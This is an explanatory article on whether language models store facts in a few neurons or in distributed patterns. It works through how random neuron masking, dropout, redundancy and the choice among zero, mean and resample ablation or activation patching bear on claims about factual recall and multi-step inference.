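# Localised and distributed representations in language models: what masking neurons shows about factual recall and multi-step inference

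## What do localised, sparse and distributed mean in a neural network?

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and it stores what it has learned in the weights. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about how such a network represents any one thing, such as a word, a face or a fact. A representation is localised if the thing depends on one unit or a few identifiable units. It is distributed if many units represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things. The dispute began with brains and small simulated networks. Large language models have revived it because they answer questions about the world and work through problems, although nobody decided where in the network either ability should be located. Researchers can also switch off any unit in a model, see what the model can no longer do, and switch the unit on again, which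 no neurologist could do with a brain.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which at first encodes little more than the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both the heads and the MLP block read from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

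"Neuron" here means one hidden unit of an MLP block. Write x for the vector that enters the block. Neuron i has a set of input weights kᵢ and a set of output weights vᵢ, both fixed once training ends. Its activation is

aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x),

where the dot product measures how well x matches the pattern kᵢ, and f is a function that suppresses negative matches. The block then adds the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … to the residual stream. So a neuron detects a pattern and writes a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. (Many newer models compute aᵢ from two such matches multiplied together, which makes no difference to the rest of the picture.) Masking a neuron means switching it off during a forward pass, usually by setting aᵢ to zero, so that vᵢ drops out of the sum. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a common subject of such experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads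 and 3,072 neurons in each, or 36,864 neurons in all. Current models are far larger.

### Four animals and four units

Suppose a network has to represent four animals with four units, each either on (1) or off (0). The table shows two ways to do this.

| Animal | One unit each | Patterns over all four |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| horse | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
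| cow | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call the one-unit scheme a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, the chapter from which most later usage comes. Its structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge, which makes it easy to understand and build. Patterns over all four units don't mirror the knowledge in this way. Unit 1 is on for both cat and dog, so it would make no sense to name it after either.

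A code is sparse when only a small fraction of its units is active for any one item. A sparse code can also be distributed. For example, a code that activates ten of its five hundred units for each item is sparse, and it is also distributed if each of those ten units serves other items too. Writers often confuse sparse coding with localised coding. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on vision networks, introduces sparse coding as the theory that specific neurons fire only for one complex stimulus, and contrasts it with distributed coding.

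Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately how many units an item needs, how many items a unit serves, and whether a second set of units could do the same job. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the first two quantities with a network that maps written words to meanings through a middle layer. Each word activates u middle units, and each middle unit responds to a set of w words, such as all four-letter words with a given beginning. A middle unit supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and a feature comes on only if all the active middle units support it.

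The danger is that a wrong feature comes on by accident. Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning includes that feature. The chance that none of the other w − 1 words in a unit's set includes it is (1 − p)^(w−1), and in that case the unit withholds its support and the feature stays off. For the feature to come on wrongly, all u units have to support it by chance, which happens with probability

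f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

With p = 0.01, u = 10 and w = 20, f is about 2.5 in a hundred million, so the code makes almost no errors. A vocabulary of a thousand words would then need 1,000 × 10 / 20 = 500 middle units, half as many as a scheme with one unit per word. Each word activates 2 per cent of these units. This is the sparse and distributed code of the previous example.

Neither u nor w measures redundancy, which means having more than one set of components that can each do the same job. In the distributed animal code, switching off unit 1 changes cat from 1 1 0 0 to 0 1 0 0. A decoder that picks the nearest stored pattern can then no longer tell cat from horse, since each differs from the damaged pattern in one place. Losing one unit has made cat ambiguous even though the code is distributed. Adding a second copy of the four units would prevent this, because cat would remain the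 nearest pattern after any single loss. The localised code can also be made redundant, by giving each animal two units of its own.

The word network has the same weakness. A feature turns on only if every active middle unit supports it, so one missing connection is enough to keep a correct feature off. Hinton and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold and adding middle units to offset the extra false features this lets in. A distributed code therefore needs extra units to tolerate damage, as a localised one does, and a representation can be distributed without being robust to damage.

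### Neurons and directions

So far a unit has meant a single neuron, but other choices are possible. The activations of a group of neurons at a given moment form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space that doesn't lie along any axis.

A simple example uses two neurons whose activations, for simplicity, can be negative. Three concepts, A, B and C, have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The test for a concept is the dot product of the current activations with its direction. When only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C each give −0.5, so a later component can easily distinguish them. When A and B occur together, their tests both give 0.5 and the test for C gives −1. When all three occur together, the vectors cancel and every test gives 0. Two neurons can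 therefore represent three concepts if the concepts seldom occur together. Researchers call this superposition.

Concept A lies wholly on neuron 1, and masking that neuron erases it, but neuron 1 also takes part in B and C. If we rotate all three directions by ten degrees, A still has one direction to itself but extends over both neurons, although the tests give exactly the same results as before. A claim that a fact is localised is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the unit of description, such as neurons or directions. This matters particularly for masking experiments because they switch off neurons, not directions.

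Some recent theory addresses when a network should use single neurons to represent things. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that data arise from sparse hidden variables and that activations cannot be negative. Under those assumptions, the statistically best code gives each variable its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and becomes distributed if there are too few. Its theorem also offers an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains the distributed representations observed in networks using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many sparse quantities from few measurements. These results concern idealised networks. They make it plausible that a language model, which has far more to represent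 than it has neurons, mixes the two styles, but they cannot predict whether a particular fact will be localised or distributed.

### Graceful degradation and the grandmother cell

The expectation that distributed representations keep working well when damaged goes back to work in the 1980s, including an experiment by Hinton and colleagues. They trained a small network to link 20 letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 middle units. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. In 10,000 tests with one middle unit removed, the network failed 140 times, and the failures were spread over several words. A network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely, giving 500 failures in 10,000 tests if the tests covered all words equally. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of another word, much as certain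 patients with brain damage read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

In a further test in the same chapter, Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Accuracy also recovered on the words they had left out. This could not happen if each word had its own unit, and they propose it as a signature of distributed representation. It is arguably better evidence than the mild effect of losing one unit, which would also occur in a localised code with spare copies.

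This kind of gradual decline is usually called graceful degradation. The term also appears elsewhere in the book containing the chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), where it covers faulty input as well as lost units. One of the book's examples of graceful degradation with faulty input is a model that has a separate unit for each person in its memory, so the property was not exclusive to distributed codes. Hinton and colleagues expected a network to have different modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module, and described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A fact in a language model could likewise depend on one region of the network without having its own neuron there.

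The rival position is called the grandmother cell theory, after a neuron that would stand for one's grandmother and nobody else. The idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, which adds that the best-known candidate in the human brain, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers nonetheless defends a serious version. Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, disputed the claim that mind and brain code knowledge in distributed form, and held that a unit can code for one familiar thing without directly helping to represent anything else. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he stresses the word "familiar", since the theory never assigned individual neurons to new faces or new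 thoughts. The nearest counterpart in a language model would be an entity cell, a neuron tied to one named person or place.

Mike Page, another psychologist, uses a less demanding definition. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, Page (2000) calls a model localist if it has localist representations somewhere, even if it also has distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, specifies that every familiar item of the relevant type must have at least one unit that responds maximally to it. The words "at least one" allow a localist model to have redundant units for the same item, such as a face, and Page recommends this so that losing one unit does not mean losing the item.

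Page also shows how easily one can mistake a localised code for a distributed one. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee reported recordings from 14 face-sensitive neurons in macaque monkeys. The number of faces they could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used, and they concluded that the code was truly distributed. Page replies that a cell for his great-aunt would respond strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a wrestler who looked nothing like her. The cell therefore carries information about faces that it does not represent. He ran the same analysis on a simulated network that was localist by construction and found the same pattern as in the monkey data. The objection seems to me to apply to readings of neural activity in general, because information about an item can be present in many units even when the system needs only one of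 them.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, object that Page, a localist, decides in advance what the units mean instead of letting learning find the representations that solve the task. *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, a reply to Bowers, adds that he takes too narrow a view of what distributed representations can look like, so the existence of highly selective neurons is not enough to establish his localist view. The first objection does not apply to language models, since training determines what each neuron does. The second still applies, because a neuron that responds to only one thing may be one of many that the model uses for that thing. A researcher has to intervene on the neuron to find out.

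### Recall, inference and the hypothesis

Factual recall means producing a fact from the model's weights that the prompt does not contain. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo" has recalled a fact. If the prompt had already named Oslo as the capital, the model could have copied the answer instead.

Multi-step inference means reaching an answer through at least one intermediate result. In the prompt "Every wug is a dax. Every dax is blue. Tom is a wug. What colour is Tom?", the intermediate result is that Tom is a dax. A model may write out such steps before it answers, which is known as chain of thought, or it may carry them out within a single forward pass. Because the words are invented, no stored fact can supply the answer. The question "What is the capital of the country that the composer Edvard Grieg came from?" also takes two steps, but each step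 requires recalling a fact, so a model that could no longer recall facts could not answer it even if it could still make inferences.

The hypothesis under test is that a language model recalls a fact through a few particular neurons but carries out multi-step inference through many redundant pathways. If so, switching off randomly chosen neurons should destroy recall but leave multi-step inference intact.

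It somewhat resembles Bowers's version of the grandmother-cell theory, in which familiar things have their own individual neurons but new thoughts do not. But it also requires that recall have no backup neurons, which Bowers's theory does not include. If a fact had two separate sets of neurons, like Page's face with two cells, it could lose one set and still be recalled correctly.

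## What should random masking do to each kind of representation?

Suppose an experimenter masks each neuron in a model independently with probability p. At p = 0.1, GPT-2 small would lose about 3,700 neurons. Whether the model can still recall a given fact depends on how many neurons the fact needs and on what could replace them.

We can work out the odds with a simplified model in which each neuron either works normally or contributes nothing, and losing one neuron doesn't affect how the others behave. The last assumption doesn't hold in real transformers, but the simple case still shows which assumptions the hypothesis requires.

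### Routes and sums

Take a fact that needs all of k neurons. Each neuron escapes the mask with probability 1 − p, so the fact survives with probability

(1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 0.35, so the model loses about 65% of such facts even though 90% of its neurons still work.

The same formula is a problem for the hypothesis, because a fact that needs fewer neurons is more likely to survive masking. At p = 0.1, a fact that depends on one neuron survives 90 per cent of masks, and one that depends on three survives 73 per cent. Localised recall therefore does not by itself imply that light random masking will destroy recall. That happens only if each fact needs a fair number of neurons and none of them has a substitute.

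Now give the fact m separate routes of k neurons each, any one of which is enough. A single route fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the fact is lost only if all m routes fail, so it survives with probability

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^k)^m.

At p = 0.1, using three routes of ten neurons instead of one raises survival from 0.35 to 0.72. Arranging the same thirty neurons as ten trios of copies, with a later component that needs only one copy from each trio, raises survival to (1 − p³)^10, or 0.99. The table compares these arrangements at three masking rates. Its last column covers a code that adds up many small contributions.

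| Masking probability p | One route of 10 | Three routes of 10 | Three copies of each of 10 neurons | Signal-to-noise ratio of a 1,000-neuron sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 26 |

At p = 0.6, spare routes barely protect a fact, because random masking spreads its damage over all of them. With ten neurons per route, a fact would need about 6,600 routes for an even chance of survival, or 66,000 neurons, which is more than GPT-2 small has. If a fact has two such routes, it survives the removal of all ten neurons from one route, but not the removal of five from each. Ten neurons drawn at random from the twenty will all come from the same route only about once in 92,000 draws.

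Brains show a similar asymmetry. Damage to both hemispheres can be catastrophic even when damage of the same total extent to one hemisphere has little effect. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues reproduced this difference in a distributed network and found that it persists in simple feedforward networks.

A distributed code can avoid depending on any complete route. Suppose n neurons each add the same small amount c to the evidence for an answer. After masking, the expected total is nc(1 − p), and its standard deviation from one mask to the next is c√(np(1 − p)). The ratio of the two, the signal-to-noise ratio, is

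√(n(1 − p)/p).

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.6, about 400 neurons survive, give or take 15, and the ratio is about 26.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares two extreme cases in which each neuron fails with a small probability p. One network averages n equal inputs, and the other passes on a single input and ignores the rest. The average loss has size p in both, but the variance of the error is p/n in the averaging network and p in the other. Spreading the work over many neurons therefore makes the damage more predictable, but no smaller on average.

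A ratio of 26 is also a best case, because it assumes all 1,000 neurons push towards the right answer. If 520 push towards it and 480 push equally hard towards a wrong one, the net margin is only 40 units. At p = 0.6, with the survivors scaled up to keep the average margin at 40, the standard deviation is about 39, and the right answer wins with roughly 85 per cent of masks. Superposition makes such conflict likely, since neurons that serve many items will often push towards the wrong one. A distributed code is therefore robust to random masking only if a large majority of its neurons push towards the same answer.

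### Rescaling, and training with dropout

Even a predictable sum can be too small to use. A later neuron might respond only if the 1,000-neuron sum exceeds half its normal value. It would then respond almost always at p = 0.4, where the sum is about 600, give or take 15, and almost never at p = 0.6, where the sum is about 400. A distributed code can therefore fail quite suddenly as p increases, because everything that relies on the sum fails together.

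The usual remedy comes from dropout, a training technique. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, proposed it to stop networks from fitting accidents of their training data. For each training example they switched off a random set of units, and at test time they switched every unit on. To keep the average signal the same in both conditions, one can multiply the outgoing weights by 1 − p at test time, or multiply the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p) during training. (Srivastava and colleagues write p for the probability of keeping a unit; here it is always the probability of masking one.)

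The second method multiplies each activation by a random factor that equals 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), so rescaling restores the average size of a large sum but leaves its signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. At p = 0.6, the 1,000-neuron sum returns to an average of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 39. Rescaling helps much less when a fact depends on one neuron, because that neuron's output is correct only on average. In any single run, it writes either nothing or 2.5 times its normal output. Masking neurons without rescaling therefore puts large sums at a disadvantage that rescaling would remove.

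Dropout also affects what a network learns. Srivastava and colleagues compare ten conspiracies of five people with one conspiracy of fifty in which everybody has to play their part. By the survival formula, if each person drops out with probability 0.1, the big conspiracy succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, while at least one of the small ones succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. Removing random units throughout training favours arrangements like the small conspiracies. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that the network would copy each unit many times, because repetition is an inefficient way to protect a message against noise.

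The pressure to spread weight across inputs is easiest to see in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. They show that dropout in this case is equivalent, on average, to adding a penalty proportional to p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, each scaled by the size of its input. If ten inputs carry the same signal, a weight of 1 on a single input adds 1 unit of penalty, while a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten gives the same prediction and adds only 0.1 units in total.

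Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the best solution under dropout gives every hidden unit the same influence, measured as the length of its input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector. The evidence for nonlinear networks is mostly experimental. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that under dropout the input weights of hidden neurons align with a few shared directions, so that several neurons detect nearly the same pattern. El-Mhamdi and colleagues masked 5 per cent of the first layer in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and found that networks trained with a similar rate of dropout withstood this best.

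Dropout can also make activations sparser as a side effect, so redundancy and sparsity can increase together. *Dropout* reports that in a network of 256 hidden units, the mean activation fell from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and few units were highly active at any one time. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is a positive multiple of the inputs. This is arguably a form of co-adaptation, the reliance on particular other units that dropout is supposed to discourage.

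This argument may not apply to large language models. In *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022), adding 10 per cent dropout to the pre-training of PaLM, a Google language model, lowered its score from 55.7 to 55.4, in line with earlier findings. The loss is tiny, but it gives developers little reason to use dropout in pre-training. Any redundancy in a model trained without dropout must have another cause, and we can't assume that the redundancy exists.

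### Chains of steps

Masking tends to disrupt multi-step inference more than single-fact recall in this model, because every step in the chain must survive. If a chain has L steps that use separate neurons, and each step survives with probability s, the whole chain survives with probability s^L. With four steps, each with three alternative routes of ten neurons, s = 0.72 at p = 0.1 and the chain survives with probability 0.27. A single fact with only one ten-neuron route survives with probability 0.35, and a fact that needs only three neurons survives with probability 0.73.

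Inference can outlast recall only if every step has enough redundant routes to offset this multiplication. A fourth route at each step would raise the chain's chance of surviving to 0.45, and nine routes per step would raise it to about 0.92. The number of routes needed then rises slowly with the chain's length. A chain of forty steps needs only fourteen routes per step to stay above 0.9.

However, redundant pathways from question to answer support the hypothesis only if they meet after each step. Suppose the three routes run side by side through all four steps and never exchange results. Each complete pathway then needs forty neurons and survives with probability 0.015, so the chance that at least one of the three survives is 0.04. The figure of 0.27 applies only if any surviving route for one step can feed any route for the next.

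Building reliable machines from unreliable parts is a much older version of this problem in computer science. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) review John von Neumann's solution, which replaces each logic gate with a group of gates that repeats the calculation and takes a majority vote. If three copies each err independently with probability 0.05, the majority errs with probability 0.007, ignoring errors in the voting itself. The voting gates are unreliable too, but von Neumann showed that computations of any length can still be made as reliable as one likes if each gate's failure rate is below a threshold. For formulas built from two-input NAND gates, a common type, the threshold is about 0.09.

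Zlokapa and colleagues extend the result to neurons that output zero with probability p, as they would under random masking. For neurons with continuous noise, which simple repetition handles badly, they use a code found in grid cells, which mammals use to represent their location. In their construction, the number of neurons per operation grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation. One version, with 3,000 repetitions, tolerates the failure of about 70 per cent of connections. Long inference can therefore survive heavy random damage in principle. But these networks were designed for the purpose, with correction after every operation, and the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

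### What the proven bounds cover

Other theorems concern networks as they are, without added error correction. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, consider a network with one hidden layer whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Let ε′ be the largest error the intact network makes, ε the largest error the user will accept, and w the largest weight from a hidden neuron to the output. The network can lose any N neurons if

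N ≤ (ε − ε′)/w.

If ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and w = 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. If even one weight is as large as 0.1, the bound doesn't guarantee that the network can lose a single neuron. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui attribute this tolerance to over-provisioning, because a network with only the minimum number of neurons for its task cannot lose any.

This bound is for the worst case, in which an adversary removes the neurons with the largest weights and picks an input on which they are most active, so it is closer to targeted than to random masking. In deeper networks, the worst-case error can multiply at each layer on its way to the output. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) bounds the expected error when a subset of neurons crashes, and that bound is still exponential in the depth of the failing layer.

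El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain tighter estimates for random failures by assuming that neighbouring neurons compute similar things and that p is at most about one in a thousand. Under these conditions, the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to the width of each layer, and a layer with too few neurons becomes a single point of failure. Masking experiments on language models that remove 10 or 60 per cent of neurons are far outside this range. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that calculating the effect of random crashes to within a constant error is NP-hard in general. No known method does this efficiently for large networks, so experimenters have little choice but to sample random masks and measure the effect.

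### What an average score hides

Suppose a model knows four capitals, and p = 0.5. The neurons that can be masked give some support to the right answer for each country. The model answers correctly only if that support exceeds the fixed support of 3 that a common wrong answer gets from elsewhere. The table gives invented values for the right answers' support after two different masks, without rescaling, for a localised code with one neuron per fact and for a distributed code.

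| Capital of | Intact | Localised, mask 1 | Localised, mask 2 | Distributed, mask 1 | Distributed, mask 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Peru | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Ecuador | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Ghana | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The score is two out of four in every case. Under the localised code, a mask either removes a fact completely or leaves it intact, and a new mask removes different facts. Under the distributed code, all the margins shrink together, and the same two weakly supported facts fail each time. Comparing average scores, as *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) does for memory and reasoning, therefore cannot show which kind of code a model uses.

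The two kinds of representation differ in how results vary across facts and masks. Measuring this requires many masks and a separate record for each fact, including both the answer and the margin between right and wrong answers. Recording only whether each fact survives can mislead, because localised facts may need different numbers of neurons. At p = 0.1, a fact that needs one neuron survives 90 per cent of masks, while a fact that needs all thirty of its neurons survives 4 per cent. The same facts would therefore tend to fail under different masks in a localised code, as they would in a distributed one. The margins would still distinguish the two, because they would cluster around two values for a localised fact and around a single reduced value for a widely distributed one.

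The signal-to-noise formula can also be used to estimate how many neurons a fact is distributed across. Solving it for n gives n = r²p/(1 − p), where r is the average support for the fact divided by its standard deviation across masks. At p = 0.5, a ratio of 8 corresponds to 64 neurons that contribute equally. The estimate assumes that all contributions have the same size and sign, so n is best read as an effective number of neurons.

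Using many masks also protects against chance patterns. Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A, and have often taken this as proof of separate mechanisms. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network that appears to show double dissociations even though it has a single mechanism. These cases lie in the tails of a bell curve, since over enough random lesions, some will happen to hurt A more and others B. An experimenter who tries a few masks and reports the most striking could find a dissociation between recall and inference in either direction.

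### Where independence fails

Even though each neuron is masked independently, the effects in a transformer are not independent. For example, routes can share neurons. If three routes of ten neurons each share the same two neurons, the chance that at least one route survives at p = 0.1 falls from 0.72 to 0.66. Adding more routes through those two neurons cannot raise it above 0.81. At p = 0.6, that limit is 0.16.

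Masking can also disrupt unmasked neurons in later layers. Each layer reads a residual stream that lacks the contributions of neurons masked earlier, so an unmasked neuron may receive the wrong input and fail to activate. Many transformers also rescale the whole residual vector before a block reads it, so losing one large contribution changes the relative size of all the others.

Other dependencies make inference more likely to survive masking. In the chain calculation, every step had its own neurons. This is reasonable within one forward pass, since each layer has its own neurons and successive steps usually need successive layers. But a model that writes out a chain of thought runs the same layers again for each token. If the mask stays fixed and all four steps use the same neurons, the steps survive or fail together, and the chain survives with probability 0.72 instead of 0.27. If the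 experimenter draws a new mask for every token, those neurons have to survive four separate draws, and the probability is 0.27 again.

Finally, masking only MLP neurons leaves the attention heads intact. In the puzzle about wugs and daxes, every premise is in the prompt, so the heads may do much of the inference. If so, inference could survive more random masking than recall does, even if it has no redundant pathways.

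## What can be inferred when masking a component lowers a score?

Suppose masking fifty neurons lowers a model's score on questions about capital cities from 80 to 50 per cent. The neurons may store capitals, or they may do something that every answer requires. The masking may also have given later layers values that they never received in training. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to choose carefully the value that replaces each neuron's output and add control conditions.

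### Zero, average or another prompt's value

Ablating a component means removing its contribution to the output. The experimenter replaces the activations of selected units with other values, reruns the model on the same prompts and compares the answers. Zero ablation, the usual form of masking, sets each activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different prompt.

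The choice matters most when a neuron's usual activation is far from zero. For example, a neuron's activation might be 5.2 when the prompt is about a city and 4.8 when it isn't, with an average of 5 because both kinds of prompt are equally common. A later neuron adds this activation to evidence from elsewhere in the model, subtracts a constant of 5 fixed in training, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The table shows the later neuron's output for a prompt about a city when the other evidence contributes 1.

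| Replacement | Value used | Later neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Value from a non-city prompt | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The information about cities contributes only 0.2, and mean ablation removes exactly that amount. Substituting the non-city value has a slightly larger effect, because it replaces true information with false. Zeroing lowers the sum to −4, which turns off the later neuron. This also removes the other evidence, even though the ablated neuron never carried it.

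*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, describes a component's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes the deviation, and zero ablation removes both. But mean ablation also has drawbacks. An average over prompts about capitals preserves whatever those prompts have in common, and the average can be a value the component never produces, such as 5 for a neuron that is always at 0 or 10. In pilot tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The main experiments therefore use zeros, and the paper treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs some output from those heads.

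In many current models, it makes little difference whether masked components are set to zero or to their average activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units selected for grammatical tasks. The resulting drops in score correlate at 0.988 or more in Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation is only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often not close to zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that masking five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its arithmetic score by about 60 per cent with zeros and 55 per cent with averages.

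The replacement can matter more for the methods that select which units to mask. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) finds that several gradient-based methods identify important components well when the test replaces their values with those from another prompt, but much less well when it replaces them with zeros. A list of a model's most important neurons may therefore hold for one kind of ablation and not for another.

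### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces, for example, the output of one MLP block with the saved output. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, the block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every block shows where in the model that information matters.

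Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching preserves the information they share, whereas zeroing the block would remove all of it. For the same reason, patching can't reveal components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as one that makes the answer a place. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching rather than replacing activations with zeros or averages, partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of activity.

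Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether the replaced activations were necessary, which they were if the model stops answering "Rome". Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether the copied activations are sufficient, which they are if the model now answers "Rome". The two tests can give different results for the same component, depending on how it combines with others.

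| Arrangement | Damage A only | Restore A only |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Answer lost | Answer still wrong |
| Either A or B is enough | Answer kept | Answer restored |

The hypothesis about recall and inference is in effect a claim about which of these arrangements each one has. A fact that needs all its neurons and has no backup belongs in the top row. Redundant inference belongs in the bottom row, where damaging one pathway doesn't change the answer, but restoring one pathway brings the answer back. Masking only does damage, so masking one pathway can't distinguish a pathway that has a substitute from one that plays no part in the task. To demonstrate redundancy, an experimenter has to also test whether one pathway is sufficient, or damage several pathways at once.

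Sufficiency tests can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and makes "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. This test alone would therefore suggest that only the neuron matters. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch doesn't establish that the model needs the component, since other pathways may work equally well. Necessity tests can mislead too, because later components sometimes partly compensate for an ablated one.

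### Controls for a claim of localisation

Removing any fifty neurons may do some harm, so a claim of localisation needs a comparison with random ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure of necessity. For a circuit, meaning a set of components that some method has identified as responsible for a task, they calculate

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

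If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 70 per cent with a random set ablated and 30 per cent with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. Without the random set, the same calculation would give 0.63. Li and Subramani match the random set to the circuit in size and type of component. Matching the layers as well is stricter, because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. Drawing several random sets is also wise. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random heads lowered the score on school maths problems by 6 per cent on average, with a standard deviation almost as large.

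A circuit can pass this test without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did only slightly more harm than ablating another task's. The difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they selected the components. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points, but the neurons varied greatly between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example.

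For a single fact, the comparison has to include other facts of the same kind and other ways of asking for the same fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained masks to select heads and neurons for one fact in one question format, penalising harm to anything else. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and by at most 8 per cent elsewhere. The masks were trained to produce this pattern, so Elhelo et al. tested them on new wordings and held-out comparison facts. The result is good evidence that such a set of components exists, though other sets might pass the same tests.

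The experimenter should also read what the damaged model writes, because a model that produces gibberish will fail at every task, including capitals. Multiple-choice scores can hide this, since a broken model still guesses some answers correctly, and a score already at chance has no room to fall. Elhelo and colleagues therefore trained their multiple-choice masks to shift probability to the wrong options, so that the model still chose among the given answers. The replacement value can also affect fluency. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average of the whole weight matrix affected the generated text much as zeroing them did, while row or column averages changed it more.

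Even a specific effect can be misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor of several early home computers. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specialised for any game.

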